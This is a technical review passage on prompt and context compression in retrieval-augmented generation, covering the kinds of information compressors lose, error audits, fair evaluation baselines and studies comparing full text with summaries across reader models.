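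A compressor trained on one reader's answers may work less well with another reader, whether it writes summaries or selects text. With LLaMA-13B in place of Flan-UL2 as the reader, RECOMP's summaries scored 36.3 on Natural Questions, close to the 37.0 for full passages, but trailed by 6 points on HotpotQA. CORE's summaries still beat the full text on all four datasets after a switch to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reader, perhaps because they tend to state the answer outright. Builders who expect to replace their reader often would do better with labels that don't depend on one, such as the human-marked sentences used to train EXIT. Whichever labels they use, they should rerun the comparison with full text after each replacement, since CompAct's summaries helped one commercial model and hurt another on the same 500 questions.

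## What compression loses, and how to find and recover it

Accuracy can stay almost the same while a compressor deletes many of the answers the retriever found. To repair the compressor, a builder needs to know what kinds of information it deletes, how often, and whether the reader would have used them. The builder can recover most of the deleted information if the system keeps the full text.

### Six kinds of loss

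The most obvious loss is when a summary leaves out the answer. Xu and colleagues give an example from TriviaQA, where the question is which novel has Flora Poste moving in with her relatives, the Starkadders. The retrieved passages name Cold Comfort Farm, but RECOMP's summary, though accurate, mentions only "their rundown farm in Sussex" and is useless for answering the question.

A compressed text can also keep a fact but lose the date, amount or condition that makes it usable. In an example from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a summary keeps the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but omits the measured doses that show how strongly the drug acts on each one. Exceptions disappear just as easily, as the closed gallery at Skerrin Point did.

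Sentences copied word for word can become unclear or misleading outside their original context. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) distinguishes phrases that no longer refer to anything from phrases that now refer to the wrong thing. Suppose a selector copies "The lighthouse on Inch Rock entered service in May 1902" and then, from the next passage, "Builders finished the tower in 1909, and it entered service in 1911." The second sentence is about Port Dunmar, but a reader will probably think it is about Inch Rock.

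A broken link between passages is harder to spot, because the answer may still be in the compressed text. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, give the example "What county was Tim DuBois born in?" The compressor kept a passage about DuBois and another that places Southwest City in McDonald County, but deleted the sentence that gives Southwest City as his birthplace. The reader model replied that it didn't know. String matching would count this as full coverage because "McDonald County" is still in the text.

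Summaries can also hide disagreements between passages. If one passage gives Valmory's population as 4,100 and another gives 4,600, a summary may include only one figure or replace both with "about 4,400", which appears in neither passage.

Finally, a summary can state something that the passages don't. Another of Xu and colleagues' questions is when episode 12 of the second season of *Miraculous Ladybug* comes out. The passages give December 2017 as the date of the season's North American release on Netflix, but RECOMP's summary gives that as the release date of episode 12. A selector can't write such a sentence, but it can still create a false impression, as with the two lighthouse sentences.

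### How many answers RECOMP's compressors kept

Xu and colleagues checked whether the evidence for each Natural Questions question contained the answer string, before and after compression. They also recorded how often the reader, Flan-UL2, copied its answer from the evidence when the evidence didn't contain the right one. The survival rate is each share in the first column of figures divided by 57%. The last column is the copying rate multiplied by the share of questions whose evidence lacked the right answer.

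| Evidence | Answer present | Survival rate | EM | Wrong answer copied when the right one was absent | Wrong answer copied, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 full passages | 57% | 100% | 39.3 | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's summaries | 45% | 79% | 37.1 | 85% | 47% |
| RECOMP's summaries | 34% | 60% | 37.0 | 39% | 26% |
| RECOMP's selected sentences | 28% | 49% | 36.6 | 33% | 24% |

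The selected sentences lost half of the answers, but exact match (EM) fell by less than three points. The survival rates are only estimates, because string matching favours long texts and also counts answers that a summary's writer supplied from memory. Neither error seems big enough to explain the gap between coverage and accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that Flan-UL2 didn't always use the answer when the full passages contained it. The passages contained the answer for 57% of the questions, but Flan-UL2 answered only 39.3% correctly, so for at least 17.7% of the questions a compressor could delete the answer without lowering EM.

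Compression also removes wrong answers that the reader would have copied. One question was which host of *The Late Show* had been a correspondent for *The Daily Show*. Given the five passages, which mention Stephen Colbert and several other presenters, the reader answered "Samantha Bee". Given RECOMP's summary, which is almost entirely about Colbert, it answered correctly. Over the whole set, the reader copied a wrong answer on 35% of questions without compression and 26% with it.

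The reader can fill some of the gaps from what it learned in training, which is enough to answer 22% of the questions correctly with no evidence. With the selected sentences, EM exceeds the share of questions with the answer present, so the reader must have supplied at least 8.6% of the answers from its training. With the full passages, it can have done so for at most 8.2%, because when the answer was missing it nearly always copied something else. The reader apparently relies more on its training when the evidence is shorter. That raises the score, but the resulting answers have no support in the passages and may be out of date.

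A model that writes summaries can also supply answers from memory. Xu and colleagues show a HotpotQA summary by GPT-3.5 that contains enough information to answer a question about the composer of the ballet *The Seasons*, but the passages don't support the summary.

A high survival rate isn't enough. GPT-3.5's summaries had one, but they also gave the reader more wrong answers to copy. Xu and colleagues suspect that summarising for a question produces sentences that seem to contain its answer. The problem is even clearer with a bare list of the names in the five passages, which contained the right answer for 46% of the questions but gave an EM of only about 25, because nothing in the list indicated which name was the answer.

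### Ninety trained summaries read by hand

String matching can't show whether the rest of a summary is true, so Xu and colleagues read 30 non-empty summaries from each writer on each question set. They judged whether the passages supported each summary and whether it had enough information to answer the question.

| Writer and judgement | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
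| GPT-3.5: faithful | 90% | 97% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5: enough to answer | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5: both | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| RECOMP: faithful | 80% | 83% | 67% |
| RECOMP: enough to answer | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| RECOMP: both | 80% | 77% | 40% |

RECOMP's small model was less faithful than its teacher on every dataset, and both models did worst on HotpotQA, where they had to combine passages. Each score is based on 30 summaries, so one judgement changes it by more than three percentage points. On HotpotQA, 33% of RECOMP's summaries were judged unfaithful, which is consistent with a true rate between about 19% and 51%.

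"Enough to answer" is a weaker standard than it appears. All 30 of the RECOMP summaries judged for Natural Questions met it, but only 34% of RECOMP's summaries on that set contain the accepted answer. Empty summaries can't explain the difference, because even if a quarter were empty, as in the training data, fewer than half of the rest would contain the answer. The label seems to mean that a summary offers some answer, right or wrong. The *Miraculous Ladybug* summary, for example, met the standard. An evaluator who repeats this check should show the judges the accepted answer and ask whether the summary contains it.

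### Details that accuracy scores miss

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, checked Mistral-7B's output against the original text as well as the reference answers. They compressed the model's context with either LLMLingua, which prunes tokens, or xRAG, which turns the whole context into a single vector.

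On HotpotQA, exact match (EM) was 66.4 with the full text, 30.6 with LLMLingua, 29.7 with xRAG and 27.6 with no text. At a compression ratio of about 4, LLMLingua's token pruning removed nearly everything that made the text useful. When Łajewska and colleagues supplied only the relevant paragraphs, EM was 77.2 with the paragraphs in full and 69.6 with LLMLingua. They conclude that these methods handle long, noisy text badly, but the second test compressed the text very little, because the short prompts already fitted LLMLingua's budget. Removing about 9% of the words still lowered EM by 7.6 points.

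A language model split each response into claims and rated each claim against the source, giving a grounding score from 0 to 1 for how well the response kept to the original. When the task was to summarise scientific papers, LLMLingua lowered the similarity of the summaries to the reference abstracts by only 4%, but grounding fell from 0.97 to 0.62. A builder who tracked only similarity would have missed the invented claims.

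They also had xRAG's reader reconstruct the original text from the vector, and it recovered only 28% of the names, dates, numbers and other entities. Retraining xRAG on single sentences and then on groups of sentences raised the share to about half in the best setting. Plain numbers remained the hardest to recover.

Łajewska and colleagues didn't count entities for LLMLingua, but the count is easier for readable text, which doesn't have to be reconstructed first. A program can list the names, dates and numbers in the original and look for each one in the compressed version. Most should be missing because compression is meant to remove irrelevant text, so the count is more informative if it covers only the sentences that support the answer.

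### Larger compressors and unfamiliar facts

He and colleagues found that larger models wrote more useful summaries. *When Less is More* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for compression into vectors. Its compressors ranged from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rebuilt the text from their vectors. Questions about the rebuilt text tested for two kinds of error.

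One is to replace an unfamiliar fact with a familiar one, so that a white strawberry becomes a red one. The test passages contained deliberate changes to known facts, such as a birthplace in France for Einstein. The other error is to rearrange who did what or what a qualifier applies to, for example by turning "the doctor called the nurse" into "the nurse called the doctor". At a compression ratio of 16, the Llama compressors gave these results:

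| Measure | 3 billion parameters | 90 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the original (BLEU) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy on changed facts | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on roles and qualifiers | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The largest compressor reproduced more of the wording than the smaller ones but got more of the facts wrong. The suggested cause is that a larger model's vectors are compatible with more plausible reconstructions, so the output is more likely to be the familiar version. The larger compressor also did worse in retrieval-based question answering. On MuSiQue, F1 was 33.3 with the original text, 24.1 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen compressor and 14.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

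This is weak evidence about written summaries. The compressors had to reproduce a text exactly, which no summariser attempts, and compressors of all sizes were trained the same way, which may have suited the smaller models better. The results from He et al. are more relevant to a builder choosing a model to write summaries.

Developers can run this test on their own summarisers by changing a well-known fact in each of fifty passages, summarising the passages, and counting how often the summaries restore the familiar version. A summariser that does this will also replace a price that changed last week with the old one.

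### Dangling references

Hu and colleagues call the DuBois problem referential dangling. They measured it on bridge questions, in which one passage introduces a person, place or work and another refers to it and gives the answer. A question counts as dangling if compression keeps the answer passage but drops the introducing one.

The main compressor tested, Beaver, keeps the chunks of text whose vectors are most similar to the question's. When it kept 30% of the tokens, a compression ratio of 3.3, the dangling rate was 34% on HotpotQA and 54% on both 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. On a larger HotpotQA sample, the rate rose from 6% when Beaver kept 70% of the text to 54% when it kept 20%. On a shared set of 184 questions, Beaver's rate was 32%, while five other compressors, most of them token pruners, had rates from 48% to 60%.

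The cause is that these methods score pieces of text separately. Suppose the budget allows two sentences of equal length, and a compressor gives these invented scores:

- "Southwest City is a city in McDonald County", 0.9
- "Tim DuBois rose to prominence in Nashville", 0.7
- "He was born in Southwest City", 0.6

The first two have the highest total, 1.6, compared with 1.5 for the first and third. The sum adds nothing extra for keeping a sentence together with the one that connects it to the question. EffComp, which chooses sentences as a set, addresses this fault, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

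In their hand check of 40 dangling cases, the question needed the missing passage in 38. But in 26 of those 38, the missing passage contained the answer string, so they look more like dropped answers than like the DuBois case. Only the other 12 fit the description of an answer left without its context.

Hu and colleagues put one missing passage back into each dangling example and removed at least as many tokens of text that the annotators hadn't marked as evidence. Accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reader rose from 29% to 58% on HotpotQA, from 10% to 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 15% to 49% on MuSiQue. Stronger readers also improved on MuSiQue when both supporting passages were present, GPT-5.5 from 77.5% to 86.3% and GLM-5.2 from 69.5% to 93.7%. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 scored 91.3% either way, perhaps because it could already answer many of the questions from its training.

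Those repairs relied on human labels, and automatic repair worked much less well. A small classifier searched the deleted text for sentences that introduce something the retained text mentions, and restored up to three. This raised HotpotQA accuracy by 4.7 points while adding about 40 tokens. Restoring the same number of random sentences added 2.0 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain was 8.0 points when Hu and colleagues made sure the right sentence was among the candidates, so finding candidates seems to be the main difficulty.

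The six compressors often failed on different questions. At least one left a dangling reference on 95% of the 184 questions, but all six did so on only 5%. Combining the output of two dissimilar compressors might recover some links, although the combined text would be longer.

### An audit of wrong answers

An audit applies the earlier comparison of retrieved text, compressed text and final answer to wrong answers, one at a time:

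1. **Check that the answer is really wrong.** *Doctor-RAG* (2026) starts by looking for answers with the right content in the wrong form, such as "27 years old" for "27".
2. **Read the full retrieved passages.** If a careful person couldn't answer from them, the error belongs to retrieval.
3. **Read the compressed text alone.** If it isn't enough, the error belongs to compression, and the auditor records the kind of loss.
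4. **Assign the rest to the reader.**

The auditor should judge each text as a whole. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) instead counts chunks. It assigns the error to the reranker if the reranker dropped any chunk containing the answer, and to the generator if more than half of those chunks reached it. Both rules apply when the reranker keeps two of three such chunks. Counting suits compression even less, because losing one of three copies of a date does no harm, but the question becomes unanswerable if the lost item is one of three facts that are all needed to answer it.

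In a system that searches several times, the audit should look for the earliest loss. If the compressor drops a detail in one round, the next query can be worse as a result, and the error can look like a retrieval failure.

Steps 2 to 4 locate an error but don't prove its cause. To test it, the builder can rerun each question marked as a compression error, first with only the missing sentence restored and then with the full passages. If restoring the sentence leads to the right answer, its loss caused the error. If only the full passages do, the compressor dropped something else that mattered. If neither does, the reader model would have failed even without compression.

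Suppose a system gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the audit assigns 15 to format, 125 to retrieval, 90 to compression and 70 to reading. If restoring the missing text fixes 54 of the 90, a compressor that never lost evidence would raise accuracy by about 5.4 points, not 9. In this case, improving the retriever would probably help more.

The audit also needs a sample of right answers, because the reader's memory hides losses there.

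A builder can also test the audit. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) plants known faults in an agent's evidence, such as an empty search result or a confident false statement, and checks whether a diagnosis identifies the right stage and step. To test an audit of compression the same way, the builder can delete the answer sentence from the compressed evidence for fifty questions and count how many of the resulting errors the audit attributes to the compressor.

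Each kind of loss needs a different check and repair. These are suggestions to try first:

| Loss | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped answer | Look for each required answer before and after | Keep more text, or retrain on the missed cases |
| Missing date or condition | Compare numbers, dates and words such as "except" | Name these details in the prompt |
| Unclear reference | Ask a model what each "it" or "the tower" refers to, given only the compressed text | Add the title or the preceding sentence |
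| Broken link | Check whether all supporting sentences survive together | Choose sentences as a set |
| Hidden disagreement | Look for conflicting values in the full passages | Keep both values with their sources |
| Added statement | Test each sentence against the passages with an entailment model | Delete it, or substitute a copied sentence |

### Keeping the full text within reach

Even a better compressor will lose some information, so the system should be able to reopen the original passages. Each shortened text therefore needs an identifier that points to its source passage. If a summary combines five passages, each sentence needs its own identifiers to show which ones to reopen. The system should also save a copy of each web page it retrieves, because the live page may change.

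Storage is rarely an obstacle. At about six bytes a word, the 21 million Wikipedia passages in ALCE take up around 13 gigabytes.

The short version can serve as an index to the long one. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), which concerns the memory of conversational agents, found that relevant evidence was easier to locate with extracted facts than with the original dialogue. But a system that discards the dialogue can't recover details that the facts leave out. *HyMem* (2026) stores summaries and original text on separate levels, and uses the original text when a question needs it. *MemCoRe* (2026) places topic groups and keywords above detailed records. Such layers help only if the bottom one is complete, because a hierarchy can't restore details that never entered it, as *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) points out.

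Reopening passages on demand adds few tokens. Twenty passages of 141 tokens take 2,820 tokens in full and 470 at a compression ratio of 6. If the system reopens three passages for 30% of the questions, the average rises to about 600 tokens per question, still about a fifth of the full length. Reopening also takes time, since the reader has to process its prompt again.

It is hard to know when to reopen the full passage behind a summary. ALCE's INTERACT method left that decision to the models of 2023, and their citations improved but their answers got worse. A program could make some of these decisions instead, fetching the full passage whenever a draft answer contains a figure or a quotation, when two summaries conflict, or when an entailment model finds that a passage doesn't support the sentence citing it.

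### Raw text against processed stores

Several experiments from 2026 tested what happens when a system keeps only the processed version of a text. They concern agent memory, in which a system stores long conversations and answers questions about them later. The compressor does not see the question, so it should lose more information than the compressors described above that do.

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares three kinds of store on 1,540 questions, with five retrieved items for each. The figures are accuracy in percent:

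| Stored text | Vector search | Keyword search | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Raw text did best with every search method except keyword search, where summaries did best, probably because each item contains more of the important words. The search method mattered more than the store.

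Other tests found larger gaps. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites an experiment that varied the stored text while keeping the retriever, reranker and reader the same. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, raw chunks scored 43.9% and extracted facts scored 28.0%. On LongMemEval, a similar set, raw chunks scored 67.4% and extracted facts scored 45.4%.

In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), only raw records gave a clear benefit. They averaged 9,228 tokens, compared with 323 for summaries. Their advantage remained when the researchers padded every prompt to the same length with irrelevant text, which rules out prompt length as the cause, but the raw records still contained far more information. Writing the summaries took so many tokens that they gave better value per token only after about 5.5 uses each, and this estimate was uncertain.

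Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, tested a baseline called RAW-RAG, which cuts the original conversation into 256-token pieces, retrieves 128 of them and uses a reranker to keep 15. It beat the other memory systems in six of seven combinations of question set and reader, by 0.1 to 5.5 points. On MemoryAgentBench, adding summaries lowered its score by 5.8 points, and extracting separate facts lowered it by 19.6.

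RAW-RAG's advantage came from supplying enough evidence more often, for 45% of the MemoryAgentBench questions compared with 40% for the next-best system. Its reader made only average use of that evidence. Bao and colleagues also tested questions about facts that change during a conversation. When the evidence contained the right value, they checked whether it also contained the events that led to that value. RAW-RAG's evidence did in 62% of cases, and the other systems' in 10% to 57%.

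They then searched each complete store using the answer key, to see whether better retrieval could make up for the processing. Accuracy was 61.6% with the original sessions, about 57.5% with the two systems that store raw text, and clearly lower with the rest. Since even the raw-text systems scored below the original sessions, the gap reflects the selection and order of the evidence as well as lost information. Retrieval also loses information. On one set, a reader with the whole conversation in its prompt scored 20 points higher than with RAW-RAG.

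Petrov and colleagues, whose company makes a memory system called xmemory, report the opposite result. Their system extracts records with fields that the builder defines in advance. From a remark that a team tried the Postgres database and switched to Redis because of delays, it would record Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. It reached an F1 of 97.1% on their memory test, compared with 80% to 87% for other systems. Such records suit questions about current settings, totals and other predictable facts. They can't answer questions about details that no field covers, and in a separate extraction test the system's accuracy over whole outputs was only 62.7%. It is therefore safer to add records to the raw text than to replace it, unless privacy rules require the builder to delete the text.

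These stores help only if something prompts the reader to look in them. In the example of Valmory's four lighthouses, the second summary mentions a storm at Skerrin Point but omits Inch Rock, so a reader listing the lighthouses has no reason to reopen that passage. One remedy is to attach a short list of the names that each summary left out, such as "also mentions Inch Rock". At ten tokens per passage, this would add 200 tokens to the 470 for twenty compressed passages, so it makes most sense for list questions, where the reader can't see that an item is missing.

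## Testing whether compression improves the whole system

A compressor that deletes some answers can still improve a system's results if the other text it deletes would have misled the reader more often. Checking this requires testing the whole system, but many published tests, including ALCE's, change too much at once to give a clear result.

### What to compare with compressed text

A fair test keeps the questions, candidate passages, reader, prompt and scoring the same, and varies only the evidence in the prompt. Three comparisons are worth running:

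| Compressed text against | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The same passages in full | Whether removing text helps or hurts this reader |
| Full text cut to the same number of tokens | Whether the compressor chooses text better than the retriever's ranking does |
| No passages | How much the evidence adds to what the reader already knows |

Comparing compressed passages only with the full text can make a compressor look more useful than it is. Suppose a reader model scores 45% with twenty full passages, 44% with the same passages compressed to 470 tokens, 43% with only the top three in full (about 420 tokens), and 40% with none. The compressor keeps 98% of the full-text accuracy in a sixth of the tokens, but the top three passages do almost as well without it, and even all twenty full passages add only five points over using none.

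Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026) illustrate why the run without evidence matters in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*. They tested the token pruner LLMLingua-2 on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs. For the TriviaQA task, they shortened only the worked examples in the prompt, and scores hardly fell. But the models did just as well with no worked examples, so this result can't show what the pruner preserves.

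The comparison at equal length is harder to pass than it looks. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *REVA*, retrieved ten passages per question and shortened them to the same token budgets in several ways. The simplest method keeps the first tokens of the ranked list and throws away the rest. These are averages over three small readers, four question sets and ten budgets:

| Method | F1 | Added time (ms) |
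|---|---|---|
| First tokens of each passage | 38.8 | 16 |
| First tokens of the ranked list | 42.3 | 8 |
| Selective Context, which drops predictable text | 37.4 | 711 |
| LongLLMLingua | 41.0 | 997 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 42.8 | 258 |
| RECOMP's selector | 43.7 | 155 |
| REVA | 43.7 | 49 |

RECOMP's selector beats a baseline that takes a little from every passage by 4.9 points, but it beats one that takes the top passages whole by only 1.4. Evaluators should use the stronger baseline. REVA matched RECOMP in a third of the time because it does most of its computation in advance. It records how much attention the reader gave each word of a document during earlier questions and keeps the words with the highest averages. The table covers only questions whose passages had all appeared before, which favors REVA.

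*Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (Jha, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024) found that extractive methods could shorten a prompt tenfold with little loss of accuracy and often beat both token pruning and summaries. The extractive method was a reranker that kept the most relevant chunks whole, at about 128 tokens each, and dropped the rest. A builder who already has a reranker can therefore compare compressed text with the reranker's top few passages, uncompressed, at the same total length.

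### Separating a gain from chance

When a system answers the same questions twice, the questions with the same result both times don't help to choose between the two versions. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b questions come out right only with the first version and c only with the second, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

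*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) uses this test to compare a prompt that contains a whole set of manuals with one that contains only retrieved parts of them. Out of 324 pairs of answers, 52 were right only with the whole manuals and 27 only with retrieval. χ² is therefore 25² / 79, or 7.9, so the 7.7-point advantage for whole manuals is unlikely to be luck. Reporting b and c is more informative than reporting two averages, because a split of 152 to 127 would have produced the same 7.7-point advantage but a χ² of 2.2, which isn't convincing.

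### Twenty readers with the same compressed text

Builders often replace the reader and may leave the compressor unchanged. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, tested how much of the improvement from a better reader remains when both the old and new readers work from compressed text. They compressed the evidence for each question once, stored the result and gave the same text to between 8 and 20 readers. Storing it matters because a model may not write the same summary twice. When they ran one summariser three times on 500 questions, the text differed between runs on 23% of them.

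Their measure is upgrade retention. If reader b scores higher than reader a with full text,

retention = (b's score − a's score, with compressed text) / (b's score − a's score, with full text)

A value of 1 means the gap between the readers is unchanged, 0 means the gap is gone, and a negative value means the reader that was behind is now ahead.

On HotpotQA, the best of 20 readers scored 31.8 EM points above the worst when given full text. With sentences selected by RECOMP, the worst reader gained 23.8 points and the best lost 0.2, which narrowed the gap to 7.8 points, a retention of 24.5%. The interval is wide, from about −1% to 38%, but even at its upper end most of the gap disappeared. EXIT, tested on the same questions and readers, retained 83.6% of the gap.

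A team that compares two readers only on compressed text could therefore see a small difference and decide that the better one isn't worth its price. With 250 HotpotQA questions, only 41.7% of the reader pairs that differed significantly with full text still did with RECOMP's compressed text. Panthi and Abdelfattah estimate that a typical pair would need about six times as many questions to make up for this. Compression can also change which reader scores highest. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had the highest F1 with full text, but GPT-4.1-mini did best of the top three readers with summaries.

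Changing the evidence in other ways doesn't seem to narrow the gap between readers as much as compression does. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations, Panthi and Abdelfattah replaced the keyword retriever with one that compares vectors. This changed 46% of the passages and lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, but left 92% of the gap. A compressor called SIEVE raised accuracy by 6.3 points and left 54% of the gap.

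If the system will always use the compressor, its users will get only the smaller improvement. But that smaller improvement may be a reason to remove the compressor when the new reader arrives, so the builder needs to test both readers on the full text and on the same stored compressed text. Testing a few other readers is no substitute. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tried this with three representative readers, they caught fewer than a tenth of the cases in which two readers swapped ranks.

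### Rescued and damaged answers

Compression rescues an answer when the reader was wrong with full text and is right with compressed text, and damages one when the reverse happens. On HotpotQA, RECOMP's sentences rescued the answer in 19.1% of all question-reader pairs and damaged 35.7% of the answers that had been right with full text.

Average accuracy rose even though the readers lost 35.7% of the answers they had gotten right with full text. That loss can't be subtracted directly from the 19.1% gain, which is a share of all answers. The readers averaged 33.0% with full text, so they lost 35.7% of 33.0%, or 11.8% of all answers. Subtracting that from 19.1% gives a net gain of 7.3 points, close to the measured 7.4.

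These figures also help to explain why the gap between readers narrows. Let A be a reader's accuracy with full text, d the share of its right answers that compression damages, and u the share of its wrong answers that compression rescues. Then

accuracy with compressed text = A × (1 − d) + (1 − A) × u

Here d is 0.357 and u is 19.1 / 67.0, or 0.285. If both rates were the same for every reader, the gap between any two readers would shrink to 1 − d − u, or 36%, of its original size, because a stronger reader has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The measured retention is lower, at 24.5%. In a simulation by Panthi and Abdelfattah, shared rates explained most but not all of the extra changes in rank on HotpotQA, so compression probably does hurt some readers more than others.

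The same formula gives a break-even accuracy of u / (u + d), which is about 44% here. This compressor would help a reader that scores below that level on HotpotQA and harm one that scores above it. The 44% figure is specific to this compressor and set of questions, but a builder can calculate the break-even accuracy for any system from a few hundred paired answers.

### Wider access or fewer distractors

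Panthi and Abdelfattah's average gains vary a great deal between question sets. The figures are in points of exact match, except on LongMemEval, where a model judged the answers:

| Question set and compressor | Readers | Average gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, summaries | 10 | +18.4 | 62.3% |
| HotpotQA, prompted summaries | 9 | +13.6 | 18.1% |
| HotpotQA, RECOMP's sentences | 20 | +7.4 | 24.5% |
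| HotpotQA, EXIT | 20 | +1.7 | 83.6% |
| HotpotQA, RECOMP's summaries | 11 | −0.2 | 13.8% |
| LongMemEval, SIEVE | 15 | +5.8 | 43.2% |
| LongMemEval, summaries | 15 | +4.2 | 4.5% |
| TriviaQA, summaries | 13 | −0.4 | 42.8% |
| Natural Questions, RECOMP with full text as a fallback | 9 | +1.4 | 47.3% |
| Natural Questions, EXIT | 8 | −1.9 | 58.2% |
| Natural Questions, summaries | 20 | −1.9 | 20.2% |
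| Natural Questions, Provence | 20 | −2.3 | 40.3% |
| Natural Questions, RECOMP's sentences | 20 | −2.7 | 13.4% |

The gain on MuSiQue is the largest but the least informative. The summariser could use all of the up to 20 paragraphs that come with each question, but the readers with "full text" received only the first eight. If the paragraphs are in random order, the first eight of 20 will include both paragraphs needed for a two-step question only 15% of the time, and all four needed for a four-step question only 1% of the time. No reader could do well with so much evidence missing, and the larger group of 15 readers averaged 9.1% with full text. Much of the gain must come from evidence that the full-text readers never had.

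Panthi and Abdelfattah checked this by giving three Qwen3.5 readers every paragraph. They report how the gap between the readers changed but not how much accuracy the summaries still added, so the 18.4 points can't be divided into two parts, though the gap does put a limit on one of them. The best and worst readers were 10.6 points apart with the full paragraphs and about one point apart with the summaries. Unless the summaries made the best reader worse, they must have helped the worst one by more than nine points. With equal access, that gain comes from having less to read.

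On HotpotQA, by contrast, the readers with full text received all ten paragraphs supplied with each question, while RECOMP used only five, so access to more paragraphs can't explain RECOMP's gain of 7.4 points. Part of the gain could still come from shorter answers, because exact match and F1 both penalise extra words around a right answer.

LongMemEval avoids both problems. The compressors and the full-text readers received the same 20 retrieved items, and a model judged whether each answer was right regardless of its wording. The gains of 4.2 and 5.8 points are therefore the best evidence in the study that removing distractors helps by itself. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where one passage usually holds the whole answer, distractors evidently affected the readers less, and compression mostly lowered their scores by a point or two.

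### How readers cope with many full passages

Removing text helps more when the reader model handles that text badly. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the tasks with short answers, every prompt includes the passages that contain the answer, and a longer prompt only adds distractors. The citation tasks use ASQA and QAMPARI from ALCE, include as many retrieved passages as fit, and average the correctness and citation scores.

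| Reader | Short answers, 8K | Short answers, 128K | Citation tasks, 8K | Citation tasks, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 73.9 | 70.2 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.6 | 71.1 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 | 68.0 | 36.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0 | 56.2 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 | 43.0 | 42.7 | 8.0 |

At 8,000 tokens, all five models score about the same on short answers. At 128,000 tokens, the two best have lost only a few points, while both large open models almost never cite correctly. GPT-4o's citation score stays nearly flat, but even that is mildly disappointing because the longer prompts contain more of the answers.

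These models are two years old, but a current model isn't necessarily better. The score of Evon-Base, an open model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), falls from 62.7 to 37.2 on HELMET's short-answer tasks over the same range. Evon-Base is a base model that hasn't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so its developers left out the citation tasks.

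Prompt length itself causes some of the loss in accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the necessary information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Results for commercial models from 2024 were mixed, even when the padding was only blank space. At the greatest length, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on mathematical word problems and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini's rose by 6.2 points on the word problems and fell by 3.9 on the multiple-choice questions.

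Du and colleagues also found a remedy that needs no separate compressor. They prompted GPT-4o to copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy, which improved its results by up to 4% on RULER, a test of long inputs. Because the model extracts its own snippets, it still has to process the full text.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) held the prompt length constant and varied the distractors. Each prompt contained one snippet with the answer and 19 without it, each about 50 words long. Phi-2, a small open model, scored 52.5 EM when it saw only the snippet with the answer, and 24.5 when the 19 others were those that a keyword search ranked highest. Replacing 15 of the 19 with snippets that the search ranked far lower raised the score to 30.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 51.5 to 22.0, then rose to 26.5, although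 that last gain could be chance.

Using easier distractors recovered only about a fifth of what the readers had lost. This probably understates how much hard distractors matter, because the other four difficult snippets stayed in the prompt and *The First Drop of Ink* found that the first few hard distractors caused most of the harm. Both readers are very small by current standards.

### The case for full text

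Strong reader models need less help. *IRB* (2026) reports that every model it tested did well when the top five results included every necessary document. When some were missing, frontier models often declined to answer instead of making something up. According to *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), stronger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 do better with long inputs than with retrieved extracts, while weaker models rely more on retrieval. In the *Token Tax* comparison, even small commercial models did better with whole manuals. GPT-5.4 also did better with raw web pages than with page summaries, although the search tools in that experiment differed in other ways.

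In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and required them to cite the lines that supported each answer. They found that on questions that combine facts from several news articles, performance was limited by the search, not the reader. A search often returns one necessary chunk but misses another. Cutting articles into chunks also removes titles and other details that identify what a chunk is about.

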